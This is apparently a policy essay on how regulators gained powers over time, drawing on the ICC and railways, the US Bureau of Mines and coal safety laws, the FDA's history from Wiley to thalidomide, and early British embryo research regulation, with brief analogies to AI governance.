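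The railways defended the ICC in return. In 1950 the president proposed almost identical plans to give the chairmen of several commissions more authority. A Senate committee held hearings, which railway witnesses dominated, and considered objections to four of the plans. It supported only the objection to the ICC plan, which the Senate then rejected by 66 votes to 13.

Huntington also relies on a good deal of praise from railway companies, which is weaker evidence of capture because companies might also praise a fair regulator. And in some of what looks like capture, the Commission was obeying Congress. The Transportation Act of 1920 instructed it to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a fair return on its capital. But no such instruction explains the Commission's support for regulating lorries.

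The historian Gabriel Kolko dated the problem much earlier, arguing in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways themselves wanted federal regulation. According to The New York Review of Books, he and the economist Paul MacAvoy argued that price wars were ruining the companies' profits and that their private cartels kept collapsing because members secretly cut prices, but that the government could hold a cartel together for them. On this view, it made little difference whether the Commission began weak or strong, because the industry had shaped it from the start.

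A letter Adams wrote in 1884, when he was a director of the Union Pacific, gives this reading some support. He told Congressman John D. Long that under any bill "everything depends upon the men who, so to speak, are inside of it", and that the right men could get the desired results from it (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2008). But railways could not count on getting the right men. The Cato Institute (2015), which generally opposes regulation, describes how a change of personnel was enough to make the ICC harsher. Under its new chairman, William Morrison, the ICC began systematically challenging the railways' rates.

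The railways also fought the commission's orders in court for years and usually won, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they controlled it from the start. A defender of Kolko could reply that a company may want a regulator to exist and still resist a particular order. That is true, but shippers and farmers had their own strong reasons for wanting the 1887 law. According to American Heritage, practically every region and interest group accepted the need for federal regulation by the 1880s, which suggests that the law was a compromise among people who hoped for different things from it. More generally, the Tobin Project, an American research group, concludes that careful recent work has cast doubt on some of the best-known cases of regulatory capture, and that fully captured regulators are probably rare.

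On balance, the evidence suggests that the railways captured the ICC after it gained strong powers, mainly from the 1920s onwards. In its weak years the ICC was mostly ineffective, and the railways had less need to win it over while they could beat it in court. The powers may have contributed to capture later, because a commission with more to administer depended more on the railways' cooperation. But the agency's age, the change of presidents, shippers' fading interest and the new duty to protect the industry's income all coincided, and a single case cannot separate their effects. Bernstein's life cycle theory fits the dates about as well as Stigler's theory does.

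The railway case therefore gives little support to the fear that a weak start leads to capture. It gives hardly more to the hope that a weak start builds capacity, at least at the federal level, where the Commission spent much of its first two decades losing disputes over its own authority. That delay hurt shippers. In Massachusetts, an advisory body did learn and gain useful powers, but it could compel access to information from its first day, and the legislature was ready to act on its reports.

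## American coal mines: research first, inspection in 1941, closure orders later

Coal mines are a better test than railways, because Congress added federal powers one at a time and deaths are easier to count than unfair freight rates. The US Bureau of Mines began in 1910 as a research body whose staff could not enter a mine without the owner's permission. Its inspectors gained the right to enter mines in 1941, a limited power to close them in 1952, and the power to use fines to enforce a wide range of standards in 1969. *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010) describes the disasters that led to most of these changes, and History News Network covers the disaster that preceded the 1977 law.

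| Law | What happened before it | What federal officials could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Explosions at Monongah (362 dead) and Darr (239 dead) in 1907, and a fire at Cherry (259 dead) in 1909 | Study accidents, test equipment and train miners |
| 1941 | Coal mining deaths rose from 1,078 in 1939 to 1,388 in 1940 | Enter any coal mine and recommend changes |
| 1952 | An explosion at West Frankfort (119 dead) in 1951 | Order workers out of dangerous parts of larger mines |
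| 1969 | An explosion at Farmington (78 dead) in 1968 | Fine owners for breaking any mandatory standard |
| 1977 | A disaster in Letcher County, Kentucky (26 dead) in 1976 | Use similar powers in all mines, from within the Labor Department |

### Research without a right of entry

Coal dust was a hazard throughout this history because a small explosion can throw it into the air and ignite it, spreading flame through the tunnels. The Bureau opened an experimental mine at Bruceton, near Pittsburgh, and in October 1911 its engineers showed the public that coal dust could explode with no gas present. The remedy was rock dust, powdered stone that miners spread over the tunnel surfaces to stop the coal dust burning. Engineers suggested it by 1911, began testing it in a commercial mine in 1915, and by 1922 had confirmed at Bruceton that it helped prevent explosions.

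Most mine owners did not follow the advice. Only 8.4 percent of underground mines producing bituminous (soft) coal used rock dust in 1930, and 9.1 percent in 1940. These tended to be the biggest mines, which produced over half of underground output by 1940, so the advice protected a larger share of miners than of mines. But in 1950, 28 years after the Bruceton tests, about 70 percent of mines still did not use rock dust, and many that did seem to have used it badly.

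Safer explosives also spread slowly. The Bureau tested explosives and published a list of "permissible" ones, which had shorter, cooler flames and were less likely to ignite gas. Permissible explosives did not make up half of the explosives used in coal mines until 1929 or 1940, depending on which of Breslin's figures one uses. Black powder, an older, more dangerous explosive, remained legal underground until 1966.

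Roof bolts, long steel rods that clamp together the layers of rock above a tunnel, caught on much faster than rock dust. The Bureau helped one company try them in a coal mine in 1947, and by 1957 more than half of underground bituminous coal came from mines that used them. They prevented injuries and also replaced the timber posts that got in the way of machinery. Rock dust cost owners money and benefited them only if there was an explosion. Breslin concludes that owners were slow to adopt research that seemed to add to their costs, and that major improvements often came from laws that forced owners to make them.

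The Bureau's training was popular from the start. Its staff travelled the country in railway cars and taught more than 50,000 miners first aid, rescue and fire-fighting in the first year. By mid-1914 Bureau employees had rescued nearly 100 men from mines.

The research years therefore built expertise, and the Bureau publicised its research through exhibitions and demonstrations. But unlike the Massachusetts railway board, it did not publicise its findings about individual companies. In 1932 its safety staff wrote 204 confidential inspection reports on mines and other work sites, gave only 84 to the operators and published none. The Bureau's funding was also insecure. In 1933 budget cuts removed about a third of its staff and stopped its research on roof falls, which had long killed more miners than explosions did.

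Meanwhile, the states were responsible for enforcement. The economic historian Price Fishback found that large coal employers limited the breadth of early safety regulation, pressed for rules that officials enforced more against workers than against managers, and weakened enforcement. This is better evidence that industry captured the state regulators, which had legal powers, than any evidence in the Bureau's early record that it captured the Bureau. But the Bureau could do little about it because it was only an adviser and left enforcement to the states.

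### Inspectors who could only recommend

The 1941 law gave inspectors the right to enter mines. According to the trade magazine Coal Age, an owner who refused to let them in risked a fine of up to $500, up to 60 days in prison, or both. But owners did not have to follow any of the inspectors' recommendations.

Breslin reports that in the first four and a half years the industry voluntarily carried out about 200,000 recommendations, or 35 percent of the total. That is a lot of repairs when the law required none, but owners left almost two-thirds of the recommendations undone and presumably made the cheap repairs first.

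For a short time the government could do more, because in 1946 it took over and ran the many mines that were unionised. That July the Bureau's director issued a safety code after consulting managers and unions, as Westfield (1960) recounts in *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-59*. Officials enforced the code until March 1947, according to Henderson (1977) in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, a dissertation generally hostile to government intervention. The miners' union then kept the code in its contract with the owners.

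Congress was much more timid in 1947, when it passed a law merely asking the states to comply with federal mining rules, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015). According to MSHA, the present federal mine inspectorate, inspectors could tell owners and state agencies about violations but could not enforce anything, and the law expired after a year.

### Closure orders for some mines

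Investigators partly blamed poor rock dusting for the West Frankfort explosion, which killed 119 miners on December 21, 1951. In July 1952, Congress required mines to use enough rock dust that at least 65 percent of the material on their surfaces could not burn.

According to Henderson, the 1952 law required inspectors to order everyone out of any part of a mine where they found an imminent danger of an explosion, fire, flood or serious transport accident. For other violations they set a deadline, and they could order workers out if the owner missed it. An owner who defied such an order faced a fine of up to $2,000, but there was no fine for breaking the safety rules themselves. An owner could therefore wait for an inspector to find a violation, fix it by the deadline and pay no fine.

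The law also exempted mines with fewer than 15 underground workers. Inspectors could still visit these and make recommendations, as they had since 1941.

Even these limited powers changed what owners did. In the first year, more than 1,500 mines used rock dust for the first time, more than 1,200 stopped using black powder, and 1,200 stopped using open-flame lamps. The Bureau had known for decades about the dangers of coal dust, black powder, and open flames. Congress took another 30 years to require rock dust after engineers had spent about 11 years learning that it worked.

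In 1958, 1959, 1961 and 1963, Congress considered bills to end the small-mine exemption, but it lasted until 1966. Henderson calculates that the exempt mines' share of bituminous coal production rose from 4.6 percent before the 1952 law to 8.5 percent some years after it. Small mines were also more dangerous. From 1950 to 1965, the death rate per hour worked was on average about two and a half times as high in mines with fewer than ten workers as in those with 20 or more.

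Henderson blames the law for this shift, but the evidence is mixed. Growth was greatest among mines with one to four workers, whereas owners dodging the rules would probably have cut many mines with slightly more than 14 workers to 14. This suggests that something else was also encouraging tiny mines.

### Standards and fines

The Farmington explosion in November 1968 came at about the same time as medical research showing that many miners had black lung, a disease caused by inhaling coal dust. Henderson points out that the Farmington mine was already federally regulated, and that much of the law that followed had nothing to do with explosions. The disaster gave reformers a chance to address other dangers too.

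The 1969 law required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine. It set limits on dust in the air and let officials impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Owners who wilfully broke the rules could go to prison.

It also greatly increased the Bureau's capacity. The Bureau had 327 coal mine inspectors in March 1970, including trainees, and 1,000 by the middle of 1971. Spending on health and safety research rose from between $1 million and $3 million a year in the 1960s to $22.3 million for coal alone in fiscal year 1971. The Bureau accumulated knowledge before it gained powers, as supporters of an advisory start expect a regulator to do, but most of its inspectors and research money arrived with the powers or after them.

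### Did the powers save lives?

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, tried to measure the separate effects of the 1941, 1952 and 1969 laws on the death rate. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a law and asks whether deaths departed from it afterwards. A simple version for one law is:

$$y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the death rate in year $t$, $T$ is the year of the law, and $D_t$ is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The number $b$ is the trend before the law, $c$ is any sudden jump at the time of the law, and $d$ is any change in the trend afterwards. A study of several laws can include a $c$ and a $d$ for each.

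Lewis-Beck and Alford found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate, but they did not credit the 1952 law with the same success. Taken at face value, this means that inspection without enforcement helped in 1941, weak enforcement added little in 1952, and strong enforcement helped in 1969. They thought a law's success was related to its place in the sequence of laws and to its provisions, enforcement, coverage and aims. An early law might do well because the first inspectors to visit a mine find the problems that are easiest to fix.

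The raw numbers support some of this. The table below shows average yearly deaths per thousand coal miners, calculated from Breslin's figures.

| Years | Federal inspectors' main powers | Deaths per thousand miners |
|---|---|---|
| 1936–1940 | Enter with permission and advise | 2.27 |
| 1942–1946 | Enter by right and advise | 2.64 |
| 1947–1951 | Enter by right and advise | 1.73 |
| 1953–1957 | Close dangerous parts of larger mines | 1.56 |
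| 1965–1969 | The same, with small mines included from 1966 | 1.75 |
| 1971–1975 | Enforce broad standards with fines | 0.88 |

The 1941 result seems the least reliable. Deaths per miner were higher during the war than before it, although miners may have been working longer hours. The biggest fall came in 1949, eight years after the law. By then the union had put the federal safety code in its contract, some states had copied parts of the Bureau's standards, and mines had begun to bolt their roofs. A model that tests for a change in the trend after 1941 could attribute the effects of all this to inspection. The Bureau deserves some of the credit because it wrote the code and promoted the bolts, but that doesn't show that visits and recommendations were enough.

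Mechanisation and the shift to surface mining also complicate the comparison, because either could have changed the death rate without inspections. The number of coal miners fell from about 533,000 in 1940 to 133,000 in 1969 as machines replaced them. Output also shifted towards surface mines, which have no tunnel roof to collapse.

The 1952 law may have failed to stand out because it mainly covered explosions and electrical accidents, which Henderson's figures imply had caused only about 16 percent of deaths in underground bituminous mines. A drawback of waiting for a disaster to trigger new powers is that legislators tend to focus on the kind of accident that has just been in the news.

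Henderson also made two comparisons in which any lives saved by closure orders should have been easiest to see. Larger mines did not become safer relative to the small mines exempt from the law, and deaths from explosions and electricity did not fall significantly relative to other deaths.

The end of the exemption in 1966 provides another test, because inspectors who could previously only make recommendations to small mines could now close them. The death rate per hour in the smallest mines was 2.46 times the rate in larger ones before the change, and 1.53 times from 1967 to 1969. Henderson, a critic of regulation, concluded that the law had reduced injuries. This is the best evidence in this case that enforcement achieved something advice had not, though it covers only three years. Many small mines also closed, and if those were the most dangerous, the average would have improved even if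 no surviving mine became safer.

Henderson disagrees with Lewis-Beck and Alford about the 1969 law. By 1973, deaths per hour worked in underground bituminous mines were less than half of what the earlier trend predicted, but deaths per ton of coal had only continued their existing decline. Henderson prefers the per-ton measure because the hourly death rate can fall even when digging coal is as dangerous as before. For example, it falls by a quarter if miners spend two hours of an eight-hour shift on safety tasks that carry no risk.

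That is a fair point, but it can't easily explain a fall of more than half, because safety tasks would have to take up more than half of every shift. The hourly rate also matters more to a miner, who wants to know the chance of surviving a day's work. However, the trend Henderson used for the prediction fitted the earlier years poorly, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

*Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspectors with the 1969 powers reduced deaths and injuries, but that the fines had a negligible effect. Mine owners may therefore have resembled the Australian nursing home managers, who responded somewhat to the chance of detection but not to the severity of punishment. Frequent inspection and the threat of closure may have mattered more than the size of the fines. Because the inspectors' numbers and powers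 grew together, the national death rate cannot show how much each contributed.

The evidence for the 1977 law is more disputed. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?* argues that no reliable evidence shows that law made mines safer. But deaths per miner had already fallen by about 62 percent between 1969 and 1977, so doubts about the later law do little to weaken the case for the 1969 law.

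Strong regulation also had drawbacks. The number of underground bituminous mines fell from 5,243 in 1966 to 1,737 in 1973, and Henderson argues that the burden fell hardest on small mines, which had fewer workers over whom to spread the cost of ventilation and other equipment. Most of the small mines that closed because of the 1966 law were not unionised. Henderson thinks this helps to explain why the union and the large unionised companies lobbied for the 1966 and 1969 laws. That would fit Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, although the union also had an obvious reason to want fewer miners to die.

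### Why enforcement left the Bureau

The Bureau enforced safety law for 21 years, but its leaders increasingly separated inspectors from researchers. They split inspection from scientific work in a 1954–55 reorganisation, and after the 1969 law they put enforcement and research under different deputy directors. In 1973 the Interior Secretary moved enforcement into a new agency, which took about half of the Bureau's staff and facilities. The 1977 law transferred that agency to the Labor Department and renamed it the Mine Safety and Health Administration. Congress also created an independent commission to review most of the agency's enforcement actions.

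The official reason for the 1973 split was a possible conflict of interest, since the Bureau was also supposed to encourage mineral development. This conflict went back to 1910, when Congress told the Bureau to increase both safety and efficiency. Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* says that the early federal effort gradually became more concerned with production than with safety. According to Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969*, a speaker against the 1969 bill cited two former Bureau directors who had said that laws would not reduce the accident rate. This is weak evidence because it comes from an opponent of the bill, but it would not be surprising if people who had spent their careers persuading mine owners doubted that compulsion would work.

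The Bureau's history does not rule out turning an adviser into an enforcer. Its tests provided much of the technical content of the 1952 law, and its inspectors already knew the mines. But the Bureau also had to promote the mining industry, which conflicted with policing it. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has both "standards" and "innovation" in its name, and could face a similar conflict if Congress gave it power over developers.

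There was also a practical reason to keep researchers apart from inspectors. Breslin stresses that federal mining research depended heavily on companies that let scientists test equipment in working mines, even though this sometimes reduced production. A company might be less willing to let scientists in if they could also shut it down.

Separating research from enforcement created a new problem, because the enforcers did not have to follow the researchers' advice. When Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1996, its safety research went to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which can recommend standards but cannot make them binding. In January 2008 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the mine inspectorate to accept the institute's scientific recommendations on exposure to health hazards, but it did not reach the Senate floor that year.

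## American food and drug regulation: laboratory expertise before control of the market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the best example for people who want a regulator to build expertise first. It grew out of a government laboratory that became famous for its research before it had much power over companies. In 1906 Congress gave the laboratory's chemists a law to enforce, and by 1962 their successors could keep any new medicine off the American market until its maker had shown it was safe and effective. Unlike the Bureau of Mines, which lost its inspectors to another department, the FDA kept its enforcement powers and gained more.

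| Law | What happened before it | What federal officials could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Press coverage of food adulteration and filthy meat-packing plants | Seize adulterated or misbranded goods and seek prosecutions, after sale |
| 1938 | About 105 deaths from a liquid medicine in 1937 | Require evidence that a new drug was safe before its maker sold it |
| 1962 | Thousands of birth defects abroad from the sedative thalidomide | Require proof that a drug worked, regulate clinical trials, and bar any drug they had not positively approved |

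### Wiley's feeding trials

At the start of the twentieth century, the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry studied what manufacturers were putting into food. Its chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, fed preservatives to volunteers to find out whether the chemicals were harmful. Twelve men ate the first meal in the Bureau's basement, and Wiley's staff steadily increased the doses over the following years. The Bureau published its first results in 1904. According to the Science History Institute, newspapers ran sensational stories about the volunteers and named them the "Poison Squad".

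Wiley used the attention to build support for a federal law. A history by the FDA credits him with uniting the General Federation of Women's Clubs, state food and drug officials, and the national associations of doctors and pharmacists behind it. Unlike his laboratory in Washington, these groups had members all over the country.

It is harder to say how much the law owed to Wiley. Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879, and parts of the food trade were asking for a federal law before Wiley came to Washington. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel set in the Chicago meat industry, provided the final push. The historian Young (1981) calls President Theodore Roosevelt a latecomer to the cause whose support was nevertheless decisive. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, list three rival explanations for the growth of federal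 regulation in this period, and only one is that it served the public interest.

The clearest sign of the Bureau's reputation is that Congress chose it to enforce the law, when it could have chosen the Commerce or Interior Department. FDA historians regard that choice as a tribute to Wiley. This is good evidence for the limited claim that expertise can decide which agency receives a new power.

### Prosecution after the sale

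The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the shipment of adulterated or misbranded food and drugs between states. Officials could ask a court to seize the goods, and the Justice Department could prosecute the seller. The Bureau was no longer an advisory body, though Wiley seems to have hoped it could behave like one. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, describes his vision that the chemists would find violations by testing products and explain them to the offenders, who would then comply.

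Many sellers of medicines did not. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the law in 1912 to cover claims that were "false and fraudulent", but this was only a partial fix, because officials had to prove both that a claim was false and that the seller was dishonest. They prosecuted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes, and lost. Banbar was not poisonous, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

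Officials had similar trouble with food. Growers sprayed fruit with insecticides that left lead and arsenic on it. The agency's scientists set a limit for these residues, but the limit was not legally binding. If a grower contested a seizure, the government had to persuade a jury that the tiny amount on those particular apples was dangerous. The agency therefore had to prove its conclusions again in each contested case, to jurors with no scientific expertise.

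### Five years of stalled bills

By 1933 the regulators had become the FDA, still within the Agriculture Department. Its chief, Walter Campbell, told Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary, that the 1906 law was inadequate, and Tugwell got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to replace it. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill, recounts what followed in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* and admits to being a biased judge of the result.

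Cavers says that most of the ideas in the bill came from FDA officials, who had learned from enforcing the old law what it lacked. The FDA wanted control of advertising and cosmetics and a clearer right to inspect factories, according to its *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. This supports the case for gaining experience before writing detailed rules. But the agency gained that experience through 27 years of prosecuting people, much of it by finding out in court what it could not do.

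A federal law forbade the FDA to spend public money on lobbying Congress, so the agency put together an exhibition of products that it could not regulate, or could regulate only with difficulty. A columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, one display showed letters from diabetics thanking the maker of Banbar for saving their lives, next to the same patients' death certificates from several months later.

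Even this clear demonstration was not enough. The affected industries had factories, farms or shops in almost every congressional district. Newspapers feared losing advertising and mostly ignored the bill. The New York Times seems to have put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers thinks the industries expected some law to pass eventually and tried to make it as narrow as they could.

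Opponents of stronger FDA powers had a good deal of success. The FDA's most effective power against a dangerous or fraudulent product was to seize it in many places at once, which forced the maker to defend it in many courts. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit this power for misbranded goods. In 1936 the House refused, by 190 votes to 70, to let the FDA regulate even those advertisements that affected health. It preferred to leave advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which could do little more than order an advertiser to stop. The Commission lobbied hard for this and had former congressmen among its members. One representative asked his colleagues whether they wanted to give the job to Tugwell, whom many of them disliked, or to "such men as Judge Davis", a former member of the House.

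The bills also did not require companies to get permission before selling a drug, though the FDA later became famous for its power to require this. Cavers thought a general licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would never have accepted it. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific problems involved.

### The 1937 sulfanilamide deaths

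Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for streptococcal infections, as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. A few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

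Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", beginning in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. The association identified the poison in its laboratory and put out warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York.

When FDA inspectors reached the company, it had already sent more than 1,000 telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The inspectors insisted on a second, stronger message. Then almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles. They read thousands of order slips, questioned 200 travelling salesmen and searched for patients whom druggists had recorded only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old" or "Mrs. Jackson". A woman in East St. Louis said she had destroyed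 her bottle, but when questioned further she said she had thrown it out of a window. The inspector found it unbroken in the alley, with enough left to kill a child. In South Carolina an inspector found another bottle on a man's grave, where his family had left his medicines, as was the custom.

They recovered about 98 percent of the 240 gallons. Patients drank the other six gallons or so, and Undark's *How Tragedy Changed the FDA* (2026) puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits the search with saving as many as 4,000 lives. That is close to the result of assuming the same death rate for the recovered gallons, since 105 deaths from six gallons is about 18 per gallon, or roughly 4,200 for the remaining 234. The true figure was probably lower because the radio warnings would have put many people off, but it could still have been very large.

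The government could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because its label was false. Selling a poisonous medicine was legal, but an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. Even with the false label, FDA staff could not make people answer questions. One salesman in Texas told them where his bottles had gone only after state authorities put him in jail. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility for the deaths. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, he later pleaded guilty to charges under the 1906 Act and paid a fine of $16,800, or $160 for each person who died.

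Senator Copeland, who had sponsored the reform bills, and a colleague in the House now proposed requiring companies to convince the Agriculture Department that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Senate had argued about seizures and advertising for years, but it passed Copeland's version without debate in May 1938. Congress wrote the House version into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed in June.

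The disaster did little for the FDA's other requests. Congress still gave control of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission five months after the deaths, and apple growers kept fighting the residue limits until the final weeks. As with coal mine explosions, legislators mainly granted the power that would have prevented the last accident.

### Thalidomide and the power to say no

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that women in Europe were taking for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. According to the clinical scientist Mikkael Sekeres, whom Undark interviewed, she did not believe any drug could be free of side effects, and she asked for more data. The company sent what amounted to testimonials from doctors. She asked again and was still asking when news arrived from abroad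 that the drug caused severe birth defects.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, which had a much larger population. Capital & Main reports fewer than 50 American cases and at least 10,000 children harmed in Europe. The American cases occurred because the company had given samples to doctors, who passed them to patients while the application was pending. The 1938 law controlled sales much better than it controlled experiments. A frontier AI law that applied only to released models would have the same gap, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates.

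Contrary to the usual version of this story, the FDA did not discover that thalidomide caused birth defects, as Charles Hooper and David Henderson point out in an article for the Cato Institute. It found out when the public did, and the company then withdrew its application voluntarily. This makes the legal power look more important. Kelsey only had to notice that the evidence for thalidomide's safety was poor, and the law let her keep it off the market while she waited for something better. A regulator without that power would have had to prove the danger itself, and nobody at the FDA could have done so in 1960. Officials must understand a technology well to write detailed rules, but they can refuse weak evidence with less knowledge, provided someone is able to recognise it. People who want officials to learn more before they get powers tend to assume that using powers sensibly always requires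 the deeper understanding.

The law that followed in 1962, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required companies to demonstrate effectiveness as well as safety through rigorous testing, as EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* explains. The law did not address the thalidomide problem very directly, because thalidomide was unsafe and regulators had already caught it under the 1938 law. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted stronger drug regulation for years, and thalidomide gave him the chance to pass it.

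### Did reputation bring the powers?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who doubts Stigler's evidence, has written two books on how agencies gain power. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines reputations and networks in American agencies from 1862 to 1928, including Wiley's. *Reputation and Power* extends the argument to the FDA's control of medicines. Carpenter thinks the FDA became powerful because the public admired it, Congress respected it, companies feared it and scientists broadly accepted it.

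A rival explanation is that disasters create regulators, because a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes this view as common among scholars and as an alternative to capture theory. Carpenter thinks it leaves out the people who turned the event into a law. A former FDA official's review of his book in Asterisk magazine summarises his evidence. The 1937 deaths got limited news coverage until a report that the Agriculture Department helped to write drew attention to the death of a young girl. In July 1962, when the reform bill was foundering, the Washington Post presented Kelsey as a heroine in a story that Kefauver's own subcommittee had leaked. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the law in October.

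Carpenter also stresses that the FDA performed well in both crises, so legislators could believe that it would use new powers competently. This seems right, because a botched search in 1937 might have persuaded Congress to look for a different agency.

Cavers's account also gives Carpenter some support. Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about the 1938 law, even after it passed, which would be surprising if public anger had driven it. Five months later, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Women's organisations, a few determined legislators and the agency itself did the work of getting the law passed.

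But some evidence counts against the theory. The FDA's reputation was presumably much the same in 1936, when the House voted 190 to 70 to reject the agency in favour of a better-connected commission with weaker sanctions. Both times, the reform bills stalled until a drug had hurt people. The FDA also waited 32 years for control over new drugs, whereas the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had spent its early years losing in court, waited only 19 for control over rates. The industries differed too much for this comparison to prove anything, but it suggests that a good reputation was not enough. On this evidence, reputation helped decide which agency received new powers and how strong they were, but had much less influence on when it received them.

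Asterisk's account of 1937 is also disputed. It says that before the elixir appeared, the FDA had asked for authority to approve drugs, but Cavers, who drafted the bills, says they contained no such provision. Officials may have wanted the power but not thought it worth asking for. If so, the disaster changed what they believed Congress would accept.

The FDA had much more influence over science after it gained control of the market. It defined the phases of clinical trials and made randomised trials, which assign patients to a drug or a comparison treatment by chance, the normal standard of evidence. Some companies had begun to use such trials before 1962, but after that, any company that wanted to sell a drug had to meet the FDA's standard of proof. Carpenter calls this influence conceptual power. Much of the expertise people admire the agency for therefore came after its legal powers,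 and partly because of them.

### Too friendly or too cautious

The FDA's early history shows little sign of regulatory capture, since drug companies spent five years trying to weaken the bill the agency wanted. The more serious complaints date from after 1962. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes critics who think the industry's money has let unsafe drugs through, and patient groups and investors who think the agency delays good ones.

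The complaint about money mostly concerns a 1992 law that makes companies pay a fee when they apply for approval. The fees were meant to speed up reviews, and they did. According to the former official in Asterisk, the FDA's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and in recent years it has reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator. But the fees also made the agency look dependent on the companies it judges. In 2004 critics blamed it for reacting slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job on drug safety and effectiveness fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. This does not prove that the industry had captured the agency, since an underfunded agency may also miss dangers.

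Hooper and Henderson make the opposite complaint, arguing in a passage that Econlib reproduces that the 1962 law has caused more deaths than thalidomide did, because companies developed and sold fewer useful drugs. New drugs did often reach Europeans first in the 1960s and 1970s. But estimating how many deaths the law caused requires guessing which drugs companies would otherwise have developed and how well they would have worked, and the law also removed drugs from the market that did nothing. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* reads Carpenter's history as a story of officials entrenching and extending their own power. An agency that depends on its reputation has a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames it for a drug that kills people and seldom notices one that arrives late.

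### What the delay cost

Officials told Tugwell in 1933 that the law was inadequate, and Congress took five years to replace it. Cavers warns against blaming the 105 elixir deaths on that delay. He thinks the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed the first draft at once, because Massengill could still have sold the elixir without asking anyone's permission. The FDA would only have had a better reason to seize it. It is fairer to attribute the deaths to the lack, for 31 years after 1906, of any federal law requiring a company to test a medicine before selling it.

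The five-year delay had other victims, whom nobody seems to have counted. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that people were still dying or going blind from dinitrophenol, a drug introduced some years earlier. The FDA also knew that diabetics had died after taking Banbar, and it had their death certificates on display.

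## British embryo research: voluntary licensing before a statutory authority

Britain's regulation of embryo research came closer to a planned advisory start than the regulation of railways, mines or drugs by the FDA did. It followed the development of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow.

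The committee made 63 recommendations in 1984, according to Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, which reports a talk by the fertility doctor Peter Braude. It wanted legislation rather than guidance, a statutory body to license both fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on research on live embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. The committee had therefore proposed the eventual statutory regulator before the voluntary one opened.

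Warnock thought outside scrutiny would help scientists as well as restrain them. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* quotes her argument that this scrutiny would reassure the public "that no nameless horrors are going on in laboratories".

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the report that autumn firmly opposed embryo research, as *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) shows from the records. Johnson was one of the scientists who campaigned against a ban. Officials at the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical research with public money, were alarmed. An internal memo discussed setting up voluntary licensing with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. It added that the minister responsible, Norman Fowler, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was thought to be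 about to suggest voluntary licensing himself.

In December 1984 the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for anything except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. In February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. Its opponents stopped it only by making long speeches until it ran out of time.

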